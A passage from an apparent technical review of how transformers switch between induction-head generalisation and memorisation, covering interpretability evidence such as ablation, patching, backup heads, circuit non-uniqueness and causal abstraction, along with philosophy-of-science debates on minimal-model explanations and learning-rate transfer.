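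One of these patterns is that a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which favours attention to the previous state. When the researchers removed this pattern from the data, δ grew in proportion to t² instead of t, as the theory predicted.

The theory also predicts that the switch takes time proportional to N/ln N for sequences of a fixed length N. Sequences of 1,024 states should therefore take about 3.2 times as long as sequences of 256. This prediction held in the simplified transformer and in a more standard one trained with stochastic gradient descent. It failed when the more standard network used rotary positional encoding, a common way of representing the order of tokens. The researchers traced circuits in a network that uses this encoding, so the minimal model explains how a sudden switch can arise but does not predict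 its timing in that network.

### Two thresholds

The switch to an induction head takes about the same time whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues found that networks began to form induction heads at a threshold of about 94 chains. Near it, they saw the same split as Nguyen and Reddy. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head fairly early and the others did not form one within 50,000 iterations.

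If a race determines this threshold, then slowing the induction head or speeding up memorisation should raise it, because memorisation will win at higher diversities. The researchers first slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state, which didn't change how the network computes its output. The threshold about doubled. They then sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain directly, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

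Slowing the gradient is the cleaner test. The induction head needs attention to the previous state, but the competing circuit at this threshold, which memorises from frequencies, does not. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up learning but also makes the problem easier, because the network no longer has to work out the identity from the sequence. Both changes moved the threshold in the predicted direction, which supports the fourth claim in the opening section for this part of the account.

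A second threshold separates networks that eventually memorise from those that continue to generalise however long they train. Gibson and colleagues estimated this threshold by extrapolation, since no network can be trained forever. They measured how long after the induction head appeared the training loss fell below what a generalising network could achieve. This interval grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − D)², where D is the number of chains and K₂ is the threshold, and the best fit gave a K₂ of about 7,000 chains. By this formula, the interval would be 144 times as long with 6,500 chains as with 1,000, so direct observation near the threshold is impractical. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains the networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

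The researchers call limited capacity the "likely" cause of the second threshold. Their evidence comes from a minimal model with only the parts needed for memorising from transitions: an MLP that encodes pairs, an average of the encodings, and an MLP that decodes the average. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the model's threshold about tenfold. Enlarging the task vector raised the threshold, but adding a layer to the encoder made little difference. This model is therefore limited mainly by recalling each chain's probabilities rather than identifying the chain. This evidence is weaker than the interventions on the first threshold, because the researchers changed the capacity of the minimal model, not the full transformer.

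A race and a capacity limit can both be right because they explain different thresholds. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the induction head forms first, but the network has enough capacity to memorise and eventually does so. Above 7,000, it lacks the capacity to memorise. Varying the diversity around the first threshold will therefore produce evidence of a race, and training for long enough around the second will produce evidence of limited capacity. This also fits Nguyen and Reddy's results, since their MLPs could memorise every dataset they measured.

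The circuits in this study also partly overlapped, since the induction head and the circuit that memorises from transitions both use the first layer's attention to the previous state. When the network switches between them, the second layer changes from looking for matches to averaging over the sequence. In the network studied by Singh and colleagues, the first layer changed and the second stayed the same. Two transformers can therefore both switch from generalising to memorising even though a different layer changes in each.

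### Could the Bayesian model absorb the interventions?

Slowing the gradient is a useful test of the Bayesian model because it changes almost nothing in the equation. The training data and the two ideal predictors stay the same, so ΔL, K_M and K_G do too. The equation has no variable for how fast one circuit learns. If α, β and γ keep their values from ordinary training, the equation predicts that memorising will take over at the same point as before.

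Refitting the parameters could hide this failure, because the new curve might fit as well as the old one. Suppose K_M is proportional to D, K_G is small enough to ignore, ΔL hardly changes and β is 0.5. The complexity term then grows as the square root of D, so raising γ by 41 per cent would double the diversity at which the two predictors are equally probable at any given time. Lowering β could have a similar effect.

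But the refitted parameters would be hard to interpret. A higher γ would mean that the network got more evidence from each training step, even though the researchers had slowed part of its learning. A lower β would mean that complexity mattered less, even though they had not changed the architecture or the tasks. By contrast, when Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLPs and refitted the model, β fell as width increased. That change has a plausible interpretation, because a wider network may implement complex solutions more easily.

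The model might also account for the delay with its three parameters unchanged. It applies only once the network's output is close to a mixture of the two predictors, and slowing the induction head could postpone that point. The loss term would have grown by then, so the equation would favour memorising at higher diversities. But the equation would not have predicted the delay, which the researcher would have learned about by observing the network.

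None of this refutes the Bayesian model, because its published fits are for urns, regression and classification, not for these Markov chains or for networks with one circuit slowed down. The Markov task also involves four predictors instead of two, an extension that Wurgaft and colleagues left to future work. Gautam Reddy is an author of all three papers, so the accounts don't come from rival groups. A fair test would extend the model to four predictors, fit it to ordinary runs on the Markov task, and then use the same parameters to predict the runs with the slower gradient. Even if the model passed, it would give the same prediction for all 64 networks trained on 94 chains, although only some of them formed an induction head.

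## What evidence would establish a mechanism, and can it be conclusive?

A minimal model with named variables gives a researcher something to look for inside the network. For Reddy's β, which stands for attention to the previous item, the counterpart in a transformer could be the share of attention that one first-layer head gives to the previous position. The researcher should settle this definition on some training runs and test it on others, because a definition chosen after seeing the results can be adjusted to fit them. Six tests are then possible:

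| Test | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the counterpart at each checkpoint | It is absent, or changes at the wrong time | It changes only as a by-product of learning |
| Ablate it | The network does not need it | It matters, but a backup hides the damage |
| Patch it with its value from another input | It carries the wrong information | The patch works through a route the network does not normally use |
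| Remove everything else | The proposed parts are not enough | Other parts would also be enough |
| Change it, or its gradient, during training | It does not drive learning | The change also affects other parts |
| Retrain with only the assumed structure free to change | The structure cannot produce the curve | An unrestricted network learns another way |

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes a compact example of removing everything else. The researchers proposed that three directions in a transformer's weights, α, β and γ, form an induction head, while a fourth, δ, holds memorised answers. They deleted all the parameters except chosen directions and measured how well the network used its input and its memory:

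| What they kept | In-context accuracy | Memory accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 77% | 22% |
| α, β, γ and δ | 76% | 14% |
| α, β and γ | 75% | 10% |
| δ | 1% | 99% |
| Any two of α, β and γ | 0–5% | 0–6% |

The three directions are enough for in-context learning, and each is necessary. But ablation can understate a direction's contribution. Deleting δ when the other three directions were present lowered memory accuracy by only 4 percentage points, although δ on its own scored 99 per cent. The induction head was apparently masking δ's contribution.

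Deleting weights from a finished network does not show that the remaining weights could have learned the task by themselves. Muşat and colleagues addressed that question by retraining a network with three free parameters.

### What to put in a component's place

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activation with a value such as zero, its average, or its value on another input (resampling). Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also held for reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly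 the same values for every question, so although the model needed them, there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

A tiny transformer whose algorithm is known shows why zero ablation and resampling can give different results. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied one that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because only zero ablation treats finding the positions as part of the task.

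The choice of ablation method also affects the score of the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.

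Patching needs controls too. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. In one model, giving 12 neurons their values from the first-step question made the model rank the intermediate answer above the right one in 10 of 11 cases. Patching random neurons never did this. But patching in values from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead by about 85 per cent, so part of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". Patching can also activate a normally dormant pathway, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the field's illusions.

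### Backup components

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group separately.

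Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact network.

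Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They varied the strength, λ, of a signal that helped language models judge statements true or false. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 it was reversed. For most of the later components they studied, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

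E = own + γλ

Suppose "own" is 0.2 and γ is −0.3. The component contributes −0.1 in the intact network and 0.2 when λ is 0. An ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that the ablation had activated, although its response to the signal never changed.

A component that switched on would instead stay level until the signal was weak enough, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three strengths and predicted two others, with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the signal. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven worked against the main signal. Graded ablation can therefore distinguish two explanations that a single ablation cannot, although the law held only within the signal's natural range.

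### Ablation during training

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with sudden interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing this region disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. Suddenly silencing it also disrupts the circuits that receive its signals. The paper therefore distinguishes causal relevance (whether changing a part matters) from causal role (what the part does).

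A network can also recover if it continues training after an ablation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains why this can happen quickly. Deleting a feature once leaves the later weights that use it at full size, so the gradient for rebuilding it is large from the start. In System A, the two-weight network described earlier, the output returns to one half in about 0.6 units of time after w₁ is reset to 0 with w₂ left at 1, compared with 2.3 in the original run. A fast recovery is therefore not evidence that the network had a backup.

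To find out what learning depends on, researchers have to maintain an intervention during training, as Singh and colleagues did by clamping and Gibson and colleagues did by slowing a gradient. This can also give a different result from an ablation after training. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model had picked up unwanted behaviour from examples that warned against it. Setting four related features to zero during text generation left the behaviour at 88 per cent, while fine-tuning with features held at zero reduced it to 0. The fine-tuning also changed other weights, so isolating the features' effect would require a comparison with identical fine-tuning without the clamp.

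### Finding a structure because one searched for it

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some points in the scan appeared to respond because the analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of comparisons. The 2025 paper gives a similar example using a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a film review was positive, with better than chance accuracy, although the model had learned nothing about reviews. The activations still reflected the words in the input, and the classifier learned which activations went with positive reviews.

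The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control. For a claim about training, partly trained checkpoints are another control because they can show whether a structure existed before the ability it is meant to explain.

Analysts can also find different structures in the same network. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied 15,840 combinations of published methods and settings to GPT-2 small's name task, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers contributed most. The statements differed for 73 per cent of pairs. In the most common statement, the early layers contributed most, and in the second most common, the late layers did.

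Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The methods were therefore detecting some real structure, but one circuit from one method is weak evidence of where a computation happens.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers can check only a few of the possible circuits in a large network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both A and B", or "A without B, or B without A".

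One study ran every possible set of a network's neurons and connections as if it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, it then listed every way of treating the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like each formula's intermediate steps. When they swapped those neurons' activations between inputs, the output had to change exactly as the formula predicted. Even under this causal criterion, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

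Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

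These totals overstate the number of substantially different mechanisms. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so the behaviour rules out few circuits, and a circuit that gains one harmless connection counts as a new one. But neither point explains how two different formulas could both pass the swapping test. Circuit evidence can therefore fail to single out one mechanism, much as a training curve can. Reproducing the output is a particularly weak criterion, because the complete network may not rely on a circuit that can do the task alone.

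Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their small networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in the larger models. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Yavuz provides some evidence from language models, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

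### Stricter criteria

One response is to make the tests harder to pass. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on any example.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
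- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than a randomly added one.

Two circuits that researchers built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the other two passed none. The discovered circuits were still far better than random ones.

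Independence is especially relevant to uniqueness. If two separate circuits can each do the task, removing one leaves the other working, so neither should pass the independence test. Minimality does not help in the same way, because two different circuits can both be free of unnecessary connections.

Other criteria concern how far a finding generalises. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring specificity, a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of controls. If ablating a component lowers the score by 0.6 on the target and by 0.1 on each of two controls, its specificity is 0.75. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a trade-off between specificity and consistency. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent across inputs but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, while those made of single neurons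 were specific to a task but varied between inputs.

### Agreement between independent methods

Circuits that look different may do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

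Makou and colleagues added a positive control to check that their method did not always find agreement. They trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another. Direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the method detected the difference.

Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small, where different circuits also behaved differently. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the same discovery method, while Mahale also changed the ablation method and the measure of success. As the example with character positions showed, changing the ablation can change the task a circuit has to perform. Agreement between methods is good evidence if they test the same claim, but methods may disagree only because they test different claims.

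Changing the inputs gives a more independent check, because it doesn't require identifying a circuit first. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) count two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. They trained some image classifiers on pictures containing a small box whose position revealed the correct class. Randomising the box's position sharply reduced those models' accuracy but did not affect models trained without boxes. This test can expose a shortcut but can't distinguish two algorithms that ignore the same features of the input.

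### Causal abstraction and its limits

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) assigns each of the algorithm's variables a set of network activations and a rule that translates those activations into the variable's value. The central requirement in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) is that the network and the algorithm respond in the same way when a researcher changes matching parts of each.

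Suppose an algorithm receives two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Its intermediate variables record whether each pair matches. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on an input where both pairs match, but replaces the activations assigned to the first variable with those from an input whose first pair does not match. The algorithm's answer would change from "yes" to "no", and the network's should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

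The result depends on which translation rules the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the rule can be arbitrarily complex, some rule will align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. They also reached 100 per cent accuracy on the name task with language models that had random weights. Those models could not do the task, so the translation rule must have supplied much of the computation.

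Restricting the rule to linear functions avoids this trivial result but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Testing the rule on unseen data is also a useful check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex rule on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A linear rule that works on random networks, or a complex rule that fails on new names, should therefore count as evidence against the claimed alignment.

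### When a non-unique explanation is enough

Some researchers do not think an explanation has to be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of description, so the same circuit must have more than one, including the circuit itself as a trivial case. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways, with different underlying quantities but the same predictions.

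*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions about the network. Several explanations can be equally good if they lead to the same answers. For example, two XOR circuits that both predict the network's output are equally useful if the only question is what the network will output. If the two circuits imply different effects from removing a particular neuron, a researcher can test between them by removing it.

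The paper also distinguishes two reasons why there can be many explanations. Sometimes the evidence is too limited to separate them, and restricting the permitted explanations can help. In other cases, the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, and more targeted interventions are needed to tell them apart. A correct account of such a network would include all the pathways, so a search for a single correct circuit would fail even with perfect data.

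Evidence can therefore conclusively rule out a particular account, and it can establish what certain parts do for certain inputs at a stated level of detail. It cannot show that no other description would pass the same tests, unless the researcher can search all the alternatives.

### Testing "this curve is two circuits competing"

Suppose a transformer learns to label new items by copying from examples in its input, and later loses this ability as it memorises. Someone proposes that two circuits are competing, and offers this invented minimal model:

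dc/dt = c(2e − 0.2)

dm/dt = m(e − 0.05)

e = 1 − c − m

Here c and m are the contributions of the copying and memorising circuits to the right answer, and e is the error that remains. Copying learns twice as fast, but weight decay shrinks it four times as fast. If both start at 0.001, copying reaches about 0.8 within five units of time, and memorising overtakes it after about 61. The claim then has to survive the following steps:

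1. **Predict a new curve.** Keep the constants and double the weight decay, which changes 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.05 to 0.1. Memorising should now overtake after about 30 units. An error larger than the variation between random starts would refute these equations, though two circuits could still compete in some other way.

2. **Measure both circuits at checkpoints.** Define c as the effect, through the proposed copying heads, of changing the matching example's label. Define m as the contribution of the proposed memorising parts when the input contains no matching example. Because both circuits respond to the same error, ln c − 2 ln m should fall in a straight line, by 0.1 per unit of time. A bend or a different slope would refute the shared error, and similar values in an untrained network would discredit the measurements.

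3. **Ablate each circuit.** Use averages and resampled values, at several strengths, and repeat with the other circuit already removed. If removing the copying circuit damages recall as much as copying, the two are not separate. If it damages neither, look for backups. The proposed circuit fails if it has no effect even with those removed.

4. **Patch the copying circuit.** Insert its activations from an input where the matching example has a different label. The answer should move towards that label. If activations from unrelated inputs have the same effect, the circuit is not carrying the label.

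5. **Remove everything else.** The two circuits should still copy and recall labels. A collapse in accuracy would show that the account is incomplete. If random sets of the same size do equally well, or a different pair of circuits also passes, nothing singles out the proposed pair.

6. **Slow one circuit during training.** From the start, reduce the gradient on the memorising circuit by a fifth without changing its weight decay. The second equation becomes dm/dt = m(0.8e − 0.05), and the time until memorising overtakes should double to about 122 units. No delay would refute the model. A slower first rise in copying would suggest that the circuits share parts. Slowing the same number of unrelated weights should do neither.

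7. **Retrain with restricted structure.** First hold m at zero throughout training. Copying should rise to 0.9 and stay there, so if it fades anyway, competition is not what makes it fade. Then restore the memorising circuit and let only the two circuits' weights change. If copying no longer rises and falls, the original curve depends on something outside them.

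## Can a minimal model explain training without matching the internals?

A claim about competing circuits needs many tests because it concerns particular parts of a network. Physicists, by contrast, often explain how a system behaves without describing each part. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R, without including the position or speed of any molecule.

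A short calculation shows why it can. If a container holds N molecules of mass m, their collisions with the walls produce a pressure that satisfies

PV = N·m·⟨v²⟩ / 3

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. A gas whose molecules all move at speed 1 therefore has the same pressure as one in which half the molecules are still and half move at 1.41. But the second gas would leak more slowly through a pinhole, because leakage depends on the average speed, which is 1 in the first gas and only 0.71 in the second. The spread of speeds is irrelevant to the pressure but relevant to the leak.

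In an ordinary gas, collisions soon remove the difference by bringing the speeds to a standard distribution that depends only on the temperature and the mass of the molecules, so a physicist can predict the leak from aggregate variables too. Training does not always remove the differences between networks. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with the same perfect accuracy can learn either the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm.

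### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues model their proposed theory of training, learning mechanics, on the gas law. It would predict coarse statistics and leave out most of the detail. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble.

A good fit is not enough to meet these requirements. "Fundamental" means that any assumption about the weights must eventually follow from the basic rules of training. "Comprehensive" means that one theory should cover hidden representations and final weights as well as the training process. Luo and colleagues' loss law is mathematical, predictive and useful, but it has seven fitted constants and no variable for a representation or a weight, so it is at most a first step by these standards.

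Simon and colleagues describe one result that comes much closer to matching the internals. During full-batch gradient descent, a network's weights often oscillate along the steepest directions of the loss. Jeremy Cohen and others showed in 2025 that, with the oscillations averaged out, the weights closely follow the smooth path that gradient descent with tiny steps would take if the loss included a penalty for curvature. The learning rate controls this penalty. The theory makes accurate predictions about the weights of realistic networks but doesn't explain what those weights compute, so a model can match the internals numerically without identifying a mechanism.

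Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. The theory could still help interpretability researchers by showing when their assumptions hold, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.

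One of their central ideas, the "Discretization Hypothesis", treats a finite network as an approximation to an infinitely large one, so finite size saves computing power but generally worsens performance. They say that evidence of a general benefit that only finite size can provide would refute it. This makes the hypothesis testable, although they admit that nobody has yet made it precise.

In keeping with the requirement of humility, Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. But the best-understood mechanisms, such as those for modular addition, come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. If the theory does not apply to those networks, researchers cannot use them to check whether it agrees with a known mechanism.

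### Solving linear models first

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that researchers build such a theory by first studying networks with several layers but no nonlinear steps, and turn to nonlinearity only after finding out what these simpler models cannot explain. Their reason is that the feedback in system A, where each layer's size sets how fast the other learns, also operates in nonlinear networks.

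Their clearest example uses odd-or-even tasks of different frequencies, like those of Michaud and colleagues. The minimal model is

f(x) = Σ aₖbₖgₖ(x)

where gₖ gives the correct answer for skill k, and training changes only the strengths aₖ and bₖ. After calibration on the first skill alone, the model closely matched the times at which a two-layer nonlinear network learned the others. Those later curves are predictions, which makes them much better evidence than a separate fit to each skill.

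However, gₖ is complete before training starts, like the predictor in system B, whereas the network has to build each skill. Nam and colleagues argue that the approximation works because the frequencies differ enough for the network to learn the skills at separate times. This separation explains why the skills do not interfere, but not how the network computes any of them.

The model also overestimates how long some networks take to learn rare skills. In its equations, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so a skill ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn. The delay was shorter than this in Michaud and colleagues' networks, and shorter still in Liu and colleagues' two-task network. The two-task network was trained with Adam, while the linear theory assumes gradient descent with tiny steps. Nam and colleagues name the missing nonlinearity as the main limit of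 their approach, but these results suggest that the optimiser is another.

The linear theory also suggested a way to change training. In system A, if w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 10, w₁ changes 100 times as fast as w₂. Giving a network's later layers larger weights should therefore concentrate learning in the earlier ones. Daniel Kunin and colleagues did this to a transformer learning modular arithmetic, and it generalised with less delay. But in a two-layer linear network, learning in either layer alone has much the same effect. Concentrating learning in the earlier layers is better only because of the nonlinear steps, which the linear model omits.

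Nam and colleagues overgeneralize when they describe grokking as a change from lazy to rich training. They rely on experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who concluded that this change was sufficient but not necessary for grokking.

### Explaining by showing what does not matter

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice hold that a minimal model explains a real system because there is an argument that a whole class of systems must behave alike, not because the model and the system have features in common. The systems in the class behave alike because the details that distinguish them make no difference to that behavior.

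One of their examples is a lattice gas, a computer model in which particles hop between points on a grid and collide according to simple rules. Real fluids have no such grid, but on a large scale the particles flow through a pipe as a real fluid does. Physicists can show that most of the microscopic differences between the two do not affect the flow.

*Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) applies the idea to neurons. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin found that some crab neurons fire slowly in response to a weak current and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Neuroscientists have since found the same pattern in many animals, in neurons with very different molecular parts. Potassium channels alone come in more than 100 molecularly distinct types, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel.

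Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell explained the shared pattern in 1986. They proved that every model in a large family, whatever its other details, transforms into the same equation if it switches from rest to repeated firing in a particular way:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and r is the input current. The neuron settles at rest when r is negative and fires at a rate of √r/π when r is positive, so the rate starts from zero and doubles each time r quadruples. Neither variable stands for a channel or any other part of the neuron.

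Ross accepts that this equation alone might describe the neurons without explaining them. The explanation also needs the proof that the more detailed models reduce to it. Most minimal models of neural network training lack such a proof. For example, fitting the S-shaped formula from system A to a transformer's accuracy curve does not show that transformers with different circuits must all follow that curve.

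The scaling collapse that Qiu and colleagues found comes closer to an explanation, because the algebra shows why the number of parameters cancels out. The derivation assumes that the loss is a sum of power laws, so it explains why the curves coincide if the loss has that form, but not why the loss should have that form both for networks trained on chess and for those trained on synthetic regression.

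### The mapping requirement

David Kaplan and Carl Craver take the opposite position in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between the model and the mechanism. Without one, even a model that predicts perfectly only describes the phenomenon. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts.

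Kaplan has stated a weaker version, which requires at least one variable and some of the causal dependencies to correspond to the real system. Reddy's model of the induction head passes easily, because β stands for attention that Reddy could measure in the transformer. The Bayesian model of memorising and generalising does not pass as it stands, because its creators did not link its variables to any component. But a model could pass with one real part and several invented ones, so passing does not show that the whole model is correct.

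*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes how something could work from how it does work. Its main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which were useful long before anyone understood the mechanism. Craver uses the later research on the impulse to show what it takes to turn such a model into an explanation.

By this distinction, the linear student of Levi and colleagues explains how delayed generalisation could work, but not how Power and colleagues' transformer learned division.

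### Replies on both sides

Ross's main reply to Kaplan and Craver is that the two kinds of model answer different questions. The details of one neuron's channels can explain why that neuron fires as it does, but not why neurons with different channels fire alike. Adding more of these details would make the model apply to fewer neurons. Ross holds that a pattern shared by many systems is what needs explaining, whereas Kaplan and Craver had dismissed such a pattern as "merely suggestive". *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) also uses cases from computational neuroscience to challenge the mapping requirement.

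Ross also attributes to Kaplan and Craver the view that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding that more detail is always better. Scientists can leave details out because a complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use. This narrows the dispute, but Craver still counts the omitted details as part of the ideal explanation, whereas Batterman and Rice hold that the explanation is the fact that those details can be omitted.

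Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises a different objection to Batterman and Rice. If two systems explain each other's behaviour merely by belonging to the same class, water should explain the lattice gas as well as the lattice gas explains water, which seems wrong. Lange also argues that their account risks becoming the view they reject, that a model explains through features it shares with its target. The lattice gas and water both conserve momentum, for example, so perhaps the model explains the fluid's behaviour through such shared features.

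That second objection applies well to the linear models of training. Nam and colleagues expect these models to explain nonlinear networks because both kinds of network multiply layers together. Researchers can look for this feature and change it.

Ross's example also gives less support to ignoring the internals than it might seem to. Ermentrout and Kopell's proof applies to mathematical models of neurons, and researchers needed to know enough about real neurons to build those models and check how they start firing. The final equation has no terms for ion channels, but the evidence that it applies to a real neuron depends on research into how that neuron works. A minimal model can therefore explain a pattern across many networks without a variable for each part, but it still needs an argument that connects it to those networks.

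### One learning rate for many widths

Choosing a learning rate is a practical case where aggregate theory works. Trying many learning rates on a very large network would be too expensive, so engineers would like to find the best one on a small network. This fails in the standard setup because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider (has more units in each layer).

Greg Yang and colleagues solved much of this problem with hyperparameter transfer, which carries settings such as the learning rate from a small network to a large one. As Simon and colleagues describe it, the method writes the learning rate as

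η = η₀ × width^c

and uses theory to choose the exponent c, so that only η₀ needs tuning. If c is −1 and a rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 8,192 should be 32 times smaller, or about 0.0003. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best value after this kind of rescaling stayed nearly constant as the width changed.

The theory uses a scaling that lets the network's features change during training, however wide the network is. Suppose n units must together change the output by 1. If the network divides their sum by √n, each unit needs to change by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n is 10,000, so the features hardly change, as in lazy training. If the network divides by n instead, each unit must change by 1, whatever the width. Yang and colleagues' maximal update parameterisation uses this second scaling and adjusts the learning rates to match.

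This theory does more than fit a curve, because it starts from the architecture and tracks how much the activations change. But it doesn't require knowing what the activations represent, so an engineer can use it to choose a good learning rate without knowing about any of the network's circuits.

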